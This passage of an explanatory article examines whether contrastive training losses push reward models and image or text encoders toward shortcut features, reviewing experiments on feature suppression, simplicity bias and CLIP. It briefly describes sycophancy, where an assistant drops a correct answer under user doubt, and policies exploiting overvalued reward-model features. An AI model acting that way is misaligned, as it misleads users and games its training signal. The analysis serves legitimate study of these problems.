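# Do contrastive training signals push reward models toward shortcut features?

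## What are contrastive training, reward models and shortcut features?

Contrastive training methods teach a neural network to distinguish matching examples from non-matching ones. They are best known for letting networks learn from unlabelled photographs. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, meant to represent how much people would like that answer. Developers use these scores to train the language models behind chatbots.

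Contrastively trained image networks and reward models both learn from comparisons, and both are known to rely on easy cues. The image networks can use colour instead of the object in the picture, while reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that are long, neatly formatted or flattering. This raises the question of whether the two problems have the same cause.

### Contrastive training

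*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) described a widely used method called SimCLR. Given a photograph of a dog in a garden, the program cuts out two random pieces, resizes them, and randomly alters their colours and sharpness. One piece is the anchor and the other is the positive, the example that matches it. The pieces cut from all the other photographs in the training batch are the negatives, so each anchor in a batch of 8,192 photographs has 16,382 negatives. The network turns every piece into a vector (a list of numbers) and is trained to pick out the positive by how similar its vector is to the anchor's. The photograph needs no label saying that it shows a dog. The hope is that the network will learn to represent the dog anyway, because the dog is one of the things that both pieces have in common.

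The usual training objective for this task is InfoNCE, a name that comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. For one anchor $x$, one positive $x^+$ and $m$ negatives $x_1^-, \dots, x_m^-$, the loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{e^{s(x,\,x^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,\,x^+)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{s(x,\,x_i^-)/\tau}}
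$$

where $s$ is the similarity of two vectors. The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the positive, so the loss approaches zero as that probability approaches one. This is the ordinary loss of a classifier, except that the "classes" are the candidates in the batch.

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the difficult negatives count. Suppose the positive has a similarity of 0.9 to the anchor and two negatives have similarities of 0.5 and 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the positive gets a probability of 0.47, and the less similar negative gets 40% of the remaining probability. At a temperature of 0.1, the positive gets 0.98, and the less similar negative gets under 2% of the remaining probability. Almost all the remaining pressure to improve at the lower temperature therefore comes from the more similar negative.

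The formula contains no term for what the photograph shows, so any property that the two pieces share and the negatives lack will lower the loss, even if it has little to do with dogs. Two pieces of one photograph usually have similar colours, for example. Chen and colleagues observed that a histogram of pixel intensities is enough to tell photographs apart, which is why SimCLR distorts the colours.

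### How developers build a reward model

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers collect judgements and fit a model to them. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the basic procedure. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions and sample two answers from it for each prompt. A labeller (a person or another language model) marks the better one as the chosen answer and the other as the rejected answer.

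These labels mark one answer as better than the alternative, which doesn't mean it is correct. Some projects also let labellers record how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of up to eight points, but training usually uses only which answer they preferred.

The reward model is typically a language model with an added layer. A language model computes an internal vector for each word or word fragment it reads. The added layer turns the vector at the end of the answer into one number, the score $r(x, y)$ of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The model scores each answer separately, and the two scores are compared only in the loss.

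That loss rests on a model of paired comparisons which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i$, and the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. If one writes each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, the probability becomes $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. Training makes the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss

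$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)
$$

with $y_c$ the chosen and $y_r$ the rejected answer. If both answers get the same score, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by two points it falls to 0.13, and if the chosen answer trails by two points it rises to 2.13. Only the gap matters. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing, so a score means little until there is another score to set beside it. Lambert calls this loss contrastive, and the formula does look like InfoNCE with a single negative.

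In the last stage, the reward model replaces the labeller. The policy (the language model being trained) writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. Mistakes in the reward model are harmful at this stage because answers score higher for having any property that it overvalues. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, point out that a policy can usually change the format of its answers more easily than it can improve their content.

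### Shortcut features and feature suppression

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. In one of its examples, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The classifier had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, this helped it predict pneumonia while learning little about the disease.

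A shortcut feature is an easily detected property that lowers the training loss but is not what the developers want the model to judge. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) list length, formatting, verbosity and stock phrases as candidate shortcuts for reward models. They add that a longer chosen answer does no harm in itself, provided the model would still prefer it with the extra length removed. A correlation in the data does not show that a model relies on it.

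*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a related failure, feature suppression, in which a model uses some of the available predictive features and ignores the rest. The paper formally defines an image network as suppressing a feature if the distribution of its output vectors is exactly the same whatever value the feature takes. A network that suppresses shape would place red cubes and red balls in the same region. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2020) treats colour distribution and object class as competing features of this kind, since two pieces of one photograph generally share both.

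The two failures often occur together, but a reward model can use a shortcut without suppressing other features. For example, it might add points for length and still detect factual errors. Suppression is worse in one respect, because removing a model's preference for length will not teach it to detect errors if it never learned to.

Three examples show how a surface property can stand in for quality.

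**Length** can become a shortcut feature because longer answers often do contain more of what a reader wants. One prompt in the appendix of Zhang and colleagues' paper contains a news title about a Banksy exhibit and a list of categories to choose from. One answer is just "Arts & Culture". The other gives the same category and then repeats the title, and it won the comparison even though the repetition adds nothing. Singhal (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that a reward based purely on length reproduced most of the gains from this kind of training.

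**List formatting.** Another of their prompts is a request for five countries that start with S. One answer gives five names on a single line, separated by commas, and the other gives a short introduction and a numbered list. Both are correct, and the numbered list was preferred. But that answer also opens with a cheerful "Sure", and the two answers don't name all the same countries, so we can't tell from a single natural pair like this which difference led to the preference.

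*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) uses **sycophancy** to mean that a model seeks human approval in unwanted ways. In one of its examples, an assistant correctly names China as the largest rice producer of 2020, then apologises and switches to India when the user doubts the answer. A reward model has the corresponding problem if it rewards agreement instead of truth, by scoring an answer that persuasively agrees with a user's misconception above one that corrects it.

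Sycophancy is harder to define than the other two, because agreeing is often the right thing to do. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore define it as inappropriate agreement, which is endorsing what users assert, want or think of themselves when the model should correct them, add a caveat or maintain its position. They also point out that if most users in a dataset are right, labellers will properly favour answers that agree with them, so a model trained on those labels may learn a broader link between agreement and reward even if no labeller made a mistake.

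### Where comparison enters

"Learning from comparisons" can refer to any of several steps, and it is easy to confuse them.

Comparison can enter when a labeller judges answers. The labeller may pick one of two answers shown side by side (pairwise judging) or rate a single answer, say from 1 to 5 (pointwise judging). Pairwise judging may well draw attention to different things than pointwise judging does. If it makes length or layout more noticeable, the resulting bias is in the labels before training begins.

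Contrast can also enter through the loss, even when the answers were not judged against each other. In the UltraFeedback dataset, GPT-4 gave each of four answers per prompt separate scores for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. Developers then commonly pair the highest-rated answer with a random lower-rated one and train on the pair with a pairwise loss. Other reward models use no pairs at all. For example, a model that predicts whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct can learn from each solution and its own label.

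Finally, comparison can enter when the policy itself learns. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on chosen and rejected answers directly. Its loss has the Bradley-Terry form, with the score replaced by

$$
\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}
$$

which measures how much more probable the policy $\pi$ makes an answer than the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ did, scaled by a constant $\beta$. Lambert stresses that DPO still fits a reward model, only an implicit one. Here too there is a pointwise alternative, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can learn from single answers marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

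These distinctions matter for identifying the cause of a shortcut. If labellers prefer padded answers when comparing two side by side, a new loss function will not change that preference. And an experiment that replaces both the pairwise judgements and the pairwise loss at the same time cannot show which one caused a change.

### Two hypotheses

The strong hypothesis is that the contrastive form of the loss itself makes a reward model rely more on shortcuts. Given the same answers and judgements, a model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss would rely more on length, lists or flattery than one trained with a loss that doesn't compare answers. Support for this idea comes from work on images. Robinson and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that some networks reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss while suppressing a given feature, and that others reach it while representing that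 feature. They conclude that the loss inherently allows suppression. However, the proof doesn't show that the loss tends to cause suppression, and it concerns InfoNCE with unlimited negatives, whereas a reward model usually gets one rejected answer at a time.

According to the weak hypothesis, any learner given the same biased labels would pick up the same shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to opportunities in the data and to discriminative learning in general, which will use any feature that separates the classes well enough. Their image classifiers learned to treat grass as evidence of a cow without a contrastive loss. Recent descriptions of reward models fit this account. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the surface cues that a reward model exploits do predict the chosen answer in its training data. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes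 how a Bradley-Terry model may give detail or politeness more weight everywhere, even where they are irrelevant, if many preferred answers have those features.

Some statements that seem to favor the strong hypothesis support the weak one equally well. Liu and colleagues write that training only on pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss can encourage shortcut learning, because superficial differences between answers may correlate with the labels. But if raters give long answers high marks, a model that predicts single ratings has the same correlation in its training data.

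Separating the hypotheses would require an experiment that changes only the loss and keeps the answers and judgements fixed. One could take a set of rated answers, train one reward model to predict the ratings and another on pairs built from them, and test both on answers that differ only in length. A stronger preference for longer answers in the second model would favour the strong hypothesis, and equal preferences would favour the weak one. The test would still be imperfect, because turning ratings into pairs usually discards ties and information about how far apart the ratings were.

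Both hypotheses can also be partly right, with the labels supplying most of a bias and the loss adding some more. Finding a reward model that relies on length more than its labels warrant would not prove that the loss is responsible. Robinson and colleagues note that the choice of optimiser and network architecture biases both supervised and contrastive learners, so the extra reliance on length could come from those choices instead.

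## Do image models trained by contrast learn easy features at the expense of hard ones?

The strong hypothesis came from image experiments in 2020 and 2021. Researchers created images containing two known features, trained a network on them contrastively, and checked which feature it had learned. The networks were small by today's standards, but artificial images allow a cleaner test than natural ones because the researchers know how easy each feature is to learn and whether the training task requires it.

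Researchers usually use a linear readout to check whether a network has learned a feature. They freeze the trained network, feed it labelled images and fit a linear classifier to the vectors it produces. If the classifier can tell squares from circles, the vectors contain information about shape in an easily usable form. An untrained network serves as the baseline, since even random weights preserve some information about the images.

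### Pictures with competing features

Chen and colleagues built three datasets of this kind for *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*. In one, they pasted handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset onto photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into object classes. Each photograph got one digit, copied to nine fixed positions. SimCLR then cut two random pieces from the photograph, so both tended to show the same digit as well as the same object.

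The researchers then varied how many different digit images they used. With only a few, many negatives carry the same digit as the anchor, so the digit is little help in finding the positive. With many, the digit alone almost identifies the photograph. As the number grew, readout accuracy improved for digits and fell steeply for object classes. Batch size and the depth of the network's final layers barely affected this trade-off.

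Another dataset had two handwritten digits on a 112-by-112-pixel canvas. One was always 20 pixels wide, while the other grew from 20 to 80. The table gives the readout accuracy for the small digit, in percent.

| Training | Other digit at 20 px | 40 px | 50 px | 60 px | 70 px | 80 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 88.5 | 74.5 | 39.9 |
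| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7 | 98.3 | 87.5 | 24.9 | 19.8 | 20.3 |
| None (random weights) | 16.5 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 |

With the larger digit at 80 pixels and a temperature of 0.2, SimCLR learned almost nothing about the small digit. Its accuracy was 99.4% on the large digit but only 20.3% on the small one, close to the 16.5% of an untrained network. The lower temperature delayed the decline in small-digit accuracy but didn't prevent it.

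For the remaining dataset, Chen and colleagues added channels to the three that hold an image's colours. The new channels contained a random whole number, written in binary, with the same value at every pixel. SimCLR distorted only the colour channels, so the number was identical in the anchor and the positive. On MNIST images, a few such bits ruined the readout of the digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fewer than 15 bits made the network ignore the colour channels completely.

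This is less surprising given how few images in a batch would share a number. Fifteen bits allow 32,768 numbers, so in a batch of 1,024 images about 97% of anchors would have a number that no other image has. For those anchors, the number alone is enough to identify the positive, and using the photograph as well would barely reduce the loss. A larger batch produces more matching numbers, but each extra bit doubles the possible values, so the batch would also have to double to keep the proportion of matches about the same. Chen and colleagues estimate that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images.

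### What the controls rule out

Controls show that the added material did not simply make the pictures harder to read. A supervised network trained on ImageNet labels classified the photographs about equally well however many different digits the researchers pasted on, and supervised training kept accuracy on the small digit at 99% throughout. The control for the random bits was a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and learns to rebuild the image from it. At the same model size, the extra bits harmed the autoencoder far less than they harmed SimCLR. This makes sense, because the autoencoder could not rebuild the picture from a code that stored only the random number.

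However, comparison with negatives may not be the cause. In a preliminary experiment, Chen and colleagues also gave the random bits to BYOL, which trains a network to match two views of an image without using negatives. It suffered from suppression too. Making two views agree may therefore be enough to cause the problem.

The supervised control has a different weakness. The researchers assigned the digits without regard to what the photographs showed, so a digit could help SimCLR lower its loss but could not help the supervised network predict a label such as "dog". In the two-digit experiment, supervised training presumably rewarded the network directly for recognising the small digit. The comparison shows that labels can preserve a feature, but not how a supervised network behaves when an easy feature and a hard one both predict the label.

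Image models trained by reconstruction may also learn shortcuts. A masked autoencoder, for example, learns by filling in hidden parts of an image. *Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning* (2025) cites work in which one improved when its reconstruction targets left out fine detail, which suggests that the standard version may rely too much on texture. The same paper notes that the strong distortions used in contrastive learning can break a network's dependence on simple textures, so contrastive training may even be better at avoiding that shortcut.

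### Different solutions with the same loss

Robinson and colleagues asked whether suppression means that training has stopped too early. The proof mentioned earlier, their Proposition 1, shows that it need not, and it is short enough to follow. With unlimited negatives, and after removing some constants, InfoNCE splits into two parts:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(x^+)\|^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x^+}\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x^+)^\top f(x^-)/\tau}
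$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's vector for image $x$, which has length one and so lies on a sphere. The first part, called alignment, falls as the vectors of the anchor and the positive get closer. The second, called uniformity, is lowest when the vectors of all the images cover the sphere evenly.

Suppose that the pictures have independent features, such as colour and shape, and that the values of each feature evenly cover a sphere of the same dimension. A network that outputs only the colour maps the anchor and the positive to the same point, because they share a colour, so the alignment part of the loss is zero. Its outputs also cover the sphere evenly, because the colours do, so no network can do better on either part of the loss. A network that outputs only the shape does equally well, for the same reasons. The loss is therefore the same whether the network suppresses shape or separates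 every shape from every other.

A network that has learned only colour may therefore have nothing left to gain from further training. The assumptions are artificial, since real colours and shapes aren't evenly distributed over spheres of matching dimension. *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) traces feature suppression to the uniformity part of the loss, which quite different features can satisfy. To reduce suppression, it proposes unbalanced optimal transport, a looser way of matching the vectors to a target distribution.

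Proposition 2 concerns features that cannot help the network tell the positive from the negatives. Suppose the anchor, the positive and all the negatives in a comparison show the same shape, though the shape may change from one comparison to the next. Every network that minimises the loss then suppresses shape, which is a stronger result than the network having no reason to learn it. To minimise the loss among triangles, the network must spread them evenly over the whole sphere, and it must do the same with squares. Triangles and squares then have identical distributions, so the position of a vector carries no information about shape.

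Robinson and colleagues tested this in practice with Trifeature, a dataset of 100,000 images introduced in *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020). Each image shows one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. Robinson and colleagues switched off SimCLR's colour distortions, so colour remained a reliable clue. Across 33 networks, a lower InfoNCE loss was correlated with a better readout of colour and a worse readout of shape and texture. This shows that the loss is a poor guide to how much a network has learned. The networks differed in their training settings, though, so the result doesn't show that a single network loses shape information as its loss falls.

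### Harder negatives and a modified loss

One remedy for a network that relies on colour is to give it negatives of the same colour as the anchor. Robinson and colleagues made the task harder by lowering the temperature, which gives similar negatives more weight, and by sampling more negatives that already resembled the anchor. With an easy task, the networks represented colour well and the other features badly. Making the task harder improved their representation of shape and texture but worsened that of colour.

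Negatives that share the anchor's colour push the network towards shape and texture, but they also make colour useless for the comparison, so training removes it (Proposition 2). (Developers of reward models also use hard pairs, which a later section discusses.) In another experiment, with digits pasted on photographs, training on an overly easy task made the readout of objects worse than it had been before.

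Implicit feature modification is the authors' attempt to improve one feature without losing another. It alters the vectors instead of the images:

1. The network encodes the anchor, the positive and the negatives as usual, producing vectors $v$, $v^+$ and $v_i^-$.
2. The program finds the small change to each vector that would raise the loss most. For the positive this is a step along $-v$, away from the anchor. For a negative it is a step along $v$, towards the anchor.
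3. The program takes those steps, each of length $\varepsilon$. Because $v$ has length one, the positive's similarity to the anchor falls by $\varepsilon$ and each negative's similarity rises by $\varepsilon$.
4. The program computes the loss on the altered vectors, averages it with the ordinary loss and updates the network.

After simplification, the altered loss is

$$
\ell_\varepsilon = \log\Big(1 + e^{2\varepsilon/\tau} \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{(v \cdot v_i^- \,-\, v \cdot v^+)/\tau}\Big)
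$$

Without the factor $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$, this is the ordinary InfoNCE loss. In the earlier example, the positive has a similarity of 0.9 to the anchor, the negatives have similarities of 0.5 and 0.1, and the temperature is 0.1. The ordinary loss is about 0.018, so the network has little pressure to learn more. A step of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ changes the similarities to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, which makes the loss about seven times larger. The network must now separate the positive from the negatives by a wider margin, and the hope is that it will use additional features to do this. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't identify which features it has weakened.

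On Trifeature, the method improved the readout of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. Gains on more natural images were modest. Accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet rose from 80.4% to 81.1%. On lung scans, the share of variance explained in one measure of breathing rose from 0.566 to 0.615.

*Learning the Unlearned* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) later reported less favourable results. It confirmed that implicit feature modification helps on Trifeature, where the readout accuracy for shape rose from 0.81 to 0.99. But on images that combined CIFAR-10 photographs with MNIST digits in separate channels, accuracy for the photograph's class was 0.29 with plain SimCLR and 0.11 with the modified loss, close to the 0.10 expected from guessing among ten classes. The network may have achieved a wider margin by reading the digit more confidently, which would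 not help it learn the photograph's class.

Zhang and colleagues' method applies the logic behind Proposition 2 more deliberately. They train a network, group the images into clusters according to its vectors, and train again with negatives taken only from the anchor's cluster. If the first network sorted the images by digit, the second has to tell apart photographs with similar digits. After three rounds they join the vectors from all the rounds, so that a feature lost in one round can be kept from another. Accuracy on the photographs rose to 0.87, with the digits still at 0.99. But the method used three times as many passes through the data as implicit feature modification did, and its final vectors were three times as long. Every round still used InfoNCE, so changing the negatives and keeping the earlier vectors was enough to recover most of what SimCLR had missed.

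Another of their results makes it harder to blame the loss formula, because two methods with the same basic loss suppressed the photograph to very different degrees. MoCo-v2 trains with InfoNCE, as SimCLR does, but it takes negatives from a stored queue and encodes them with a slowly changing copy of the network. In a separate test on the same combined images, SimCLR scored 0.10 for the photographs and MoCo-v2 scored 0.77. Chen and colleagues had found that this kind of memory did not solve the problem with their random bits, so MoCo-v2's advantage may hold only when the easy feature is harder to learn than those bits.

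Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) abandon the contrastive objective in *Zero-Flow Encoders*. They argue that methods which maximise the information shared by two views are vulnerable to superficial patterns such as a watermark. Their method instead trains a network until its output contains everything in one view that helps predict the other. A network that kept only the watermark would not meet this criterion, because the rest of the view would still improve the prediction. They report that their encoder avoids the shortcut problem.

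### The role of the optimiser

Proposition 1 leaves open why training should end with the colour network when the shape network has the same loss. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, looked for the answer in the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. They analysed a linear model, which multiplies the input by a table of weights and adds a constant, together with a relative of InfoNCE called the spectral contrastive loss:

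$$
\mathcal{L} = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)^\top f(x^-))^2\big]
$$

The first term falls as matching vectors become more similar, and the second falls as non-matching vectors approach right angles. Many sets of weights can minimise this loss. Xue and colleagues focused on the minimum-norm solution, the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum, which is a common mathematical stand-in for the simplest solution.

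In their running example, the pictures show dogs and cats against a background of grass or forest. They found two conditions under which the minimum-norm solution ignores the animal.

An image model trained by contrast can lose a feature when its embedding, the output vector, has too few numbers to represent every feature. The minimum-norm solution then keeps the features along which the images vary most. If the difference between dogs and cats is not among them, that solution gives it a weight of exactly zero, even though another solution with the same loss would keep it.

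The other condition is poor augmentation. Suppose the random distortions slightly disturb the animal but leave the background intact, and the backgrounds are so varied that nearly every picture has its own. The minimum-norm solution again drops the animal, and here a longer vector doesn't help.

Experiments with real networks fit this pattern. When Xue and colleagues added two random bits to CIFAR-10 images, accuracy on the finer classes rose from 34.4% to 76.7% as they widened the network from 4 to 128 units. Widening the network increased its capacity throughout as well as the length of its output vectors, so the longer vectors may not explain the whole gain. With 15 random bits on MNIST images, longer vectors did not solve the problem, as expected if the bits acted like a unique background.

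If optimisers do favour minimum-norm solutions, suppression has at least two causes. The loss allows several solutions, and the optimiser tends to find an easy one. But Xue and colleagues proved their results for the minimum-norm solution, not for the networks that training produces. Their simulations of gradient descent on the linear model agreed with the theory. They conjecture a deeper connection between the optimiser and lost features, and note that researchers still disagree about what kind of simplicity gradient descent favours in such problems.

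The same paper examines class collapse, a failure of supervised contrastive learning in which the network can no longer distinguish subclasses, such as fluffy and smooth-haired dogs. Supervised contrastive learning treats images with the same label as matching, so two different dogs form a positive pair. This pairing partly explains the collapse. On the training images, every solution that minimises the loss gives all dogs the same vector. On new images, some of these solutions still separate the subclasses, but the minimum-norm solution doesn't.

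Xue and colleagues also saw the distinction disappear during training. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 using only its 20 broad classes, then tested whether its vectors could distinguish the 100 finer ones. Accuracy on the finer classes rose for about 200 passes through the data and then declined, while accuracy on the broad classes never dropped. The network had evidently learned the finer distinctions and then lost them with further training. Adding an unsupervised contrastive loss, which treats every image as different from every other, raised the final accuracy on the finer classes from 26.1% to 41.4%.

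Labels don't remove shortcuts created by augmentation, either. *Context-Enriched Contrastive Loss* (2025) warns that random distortion can make images look very similar, and a supervised contrastive loss may then mislead the network. According to the paper, the risk is greatest when images are small or each class has many images.

### Supervised networks prefer easy features too

If ordinary classifiers fail in the same way, none of this favours the strong hypothesis. There is good evidence that they often do, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. Chen and colleagues themselves suggested that suppression might also occur in supervised learning.

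Hermann and Lampinen had trained ordinary classifiers on Trifeature before Robinson and colleagues used it for contrastive training. In one experiment, either of two features was enough to predict the label perfectly. The networks represented one feature much better than the other, with colour ranking above shape and shape above texture. The same ranking appeared when the features were read out from untrained networks. In some layers, the less well represented feature was harder to read out after training than before.

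They also tested whether a network would rely on an easy feature when a harder one predicted the label more accurately. Each input was a string of 32 ones and zeros. One half contained a feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the other half contained a feature that required a more complicated calculation. When the difficult feature matched the label 90% of the time and the easy one matched it 80% of the time, the network still relied mainly on the easy one.

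Shah, Tamuly and colleagues made the comparison missing from Chen and colleagues' controls in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). They stacked MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 photographs so that both halves predicted the label. Every 0 appeared with a car, and every 1 with a truck. Four standard image classifiers relied entirely on the digit. Shuffling the photographs had no effect on their predictions, while shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. One of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

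The bias persisted when the simple feature was less accurate than the complex ones. In an artificial dataset, one simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time, and several complex features each predicted it perfectly. The networks used only the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy on new examples. When the researchers removed that feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%. Training several networks and combining their predictions did not fix the problem.

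Shah and colleagues proved a version of this result for networks with one hidden layer, and Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, gave a more general definition and analysis. More recent work shows that the preference for simple features can change. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used images that combine MNIST digits with CIFAR photographs, and varied the activation function, the operation that each unit applies to its input. A network with the common ReLU function relied mostly on the digits. Learned activation functions could steer it towards either the digits or the photographs, though they did not completely prevent shortcuts. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025), however, cites evidence that the choice of architecture has little effect on simplicity bias. Both findings can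 hold if switching between standard architectures affects the bias less than learning an activation function does.

*Divide and Conquer* also notes that simple features are sometimes better, because they tend to withstand small changes in appearance. Preferring them becomes harmful when they are useful only because of coincidences in the training set.

The supervised experiments undermine the idea that only contrastive losses cause suppression. Contrastive and supervised training still differ in which features can compete. A random number attached to an image can interfere with a classifier only if it happens to correlate with the label, but it can interfere with SimCLR whenever it differs between images and survives the distortions. This explains why pasted digits hurt SimCLR and not the supervised control, and why changing the distortions or the negatives can change what a network learns.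 *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a study of audio models, observes that earlier work treated suppression as a fault in the sampling or the loss, to be fixed without changing the dataset. It focuses instead on what the training examples require a model to tell apart.

In this respect, a reward model is more like the classifier than like SimCLR, because someone has marked which answer is better. A random number attached to each answer would give the model no general rule for identifying the chosen one. But in many datasets the longer answer is chosen more often, so length can help predict the label, as the digits do in Shah and colleagues' pictures.

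## Does the same thing happen in models trained on text?

Reward models take text as input, so experiments on images are only indirect evidence about them. Two other kinds of contrastively trained model also take text as input: CLIP and similar networks, which match images with captions, and text retrievers, which match search queries with documents.

### Numbers added to images and captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text. OpenAI trained both with InfoNCE on 400 million captioned images from the web. Each image is an anchor, with its own caption as the positive and the other captions in the batch as negatives. Each caption is also an anchor, with its own image as the positive and the other images as negatives.

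Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, gave such models an easy way to match photographs with captions. They used Flickr30k and the larger MS-COCO, two datasets of photographs with five captions each, and assigned every photograph its own six-digit number. They added this number in handwritten digits across the top of the photograph and as text at the end of each of its captions. They then fine-tuned CLIP on this data and trained a much smaller model, VSE++, from scratch with the same loss.

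The test was to find the right caption for a photograph and the right photograph for a caption. The score adds up the percentages of searches that ranked a correct match first, in the top five and in the top ten. There are three percentages for each direction, so the maximum is 600. Both models scored perfectly when the test material also included numbers. The table shows their scores on material without numbers.

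| Model and dataset | No numbers in training | Numbers, InfoNCE only | Numbers, with latent target decoding | Numbers, with implicit feature modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 | 495.2 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 | 235.5 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 | 3.2 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 0.7 |

VSE++ did about as well as a random ranking would. It had learned to read the numbers and nothing else of use.

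The presence of digits alone does not explain the harm. When the researchers put numbers only on the photographs or only on the captions, where they could not help with matching, CLIP's scores did not fall and VSE++'s fell very little. Using the same number throughout did not hurt CLIP either. As the range of possible numbers grew, scores on photographs and captions without numbers fell, much as scores had fallen when Chen and colleagues added random bits to images.

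The CLIP result matters most here, because a reward model also starts from a pretrained network. CLIP could already match photographs with captions, but it did so less well after five passes through the numbered data. Pretraining therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will keep using features it has already learned once an easier cue is available. But the numbers identified every pair, while length predicts the chosen answer only some of the time. The experiment also didn't test a non-contrastive loss, so it doesn't show whether another loss would have prevented the decline.

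Bleeker and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. Suppose one caption of a photograph mentions two boats and a red car, and another mentions two boats and a car on a street. Let $S$ be the information the captions share, and let $C_A$ and $C_B$ be the information specific to each. An ideal image vector would contain $S + C_A + C_B$. According to Theorem 1, InfoNCE never produces this vector, because training on the first caption leaves only $S + C_A$ and training on the second only $S + C_B$.

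The proof shows less than the claim suggests, because it assumes that training discards whatever the current caption leaves out. The only remaining step is that $S + C_A + C_B$ is larger than either of the other sums. Bleeker and colleagues acknowledge that the loss has no explicit term for discarding information, and cite earlier work as evidence that it happens. Training also pairs each photograph with all five captions in turn, so details that are useless for one caption may be needed for the next. The experiment doesn't test the theorem either. VSE++ lost even the content that all five captions shared, which it should have kept according to the theorem.

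The last two columns of the table show two attempted remedies. Latent target decoding adds a second task to the contrastive one, in which the model has to use its own vector for a caption to predict the vector that Sentence-BERT, a separate pretrained sentence encoder, gives the same caption. The model would do this badly if its vector contained only the number. Implicit feature modification, the method of Robinson and colleagues, instead makes the model separate matches from non-matches by a wider margin.

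Neither latent target decoding nor implicit feature modification restored the scores that the models reached when trained without numbers. For VSE++, latent target decoding raised the share of Flickr30k photographs whose top-ranked caption was correct from 0.1% to 24.7%, compared with 52.6% without numbers. Implicit feature modification did not help VSE++, but it helped CLIP more than latent target decoding did, raising its score on the same measure from 57.9% to 73.8%, compared with 86.9% without numbers. A likely reason is that a wider margin helps only if the network has other features to draw on, which CLIP had from pretraining and VSE++ lacked.

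### Retrievers that favour short and literal documents

Text retrievers have shortcuts that nobody planted. A dense retriever converts a query and each document into vectors, then ranks the documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested several dense retrievers on pairs of documents that differed in one property. The researchers started from Wikipedia passages in which annotators had marked individual facts, and turned each fact into a query such as "Where was James Paul Maher born?" Only one sentence in the passage contained the answer, so the researchers could move it or change the text around it. Each test used 250 queries.

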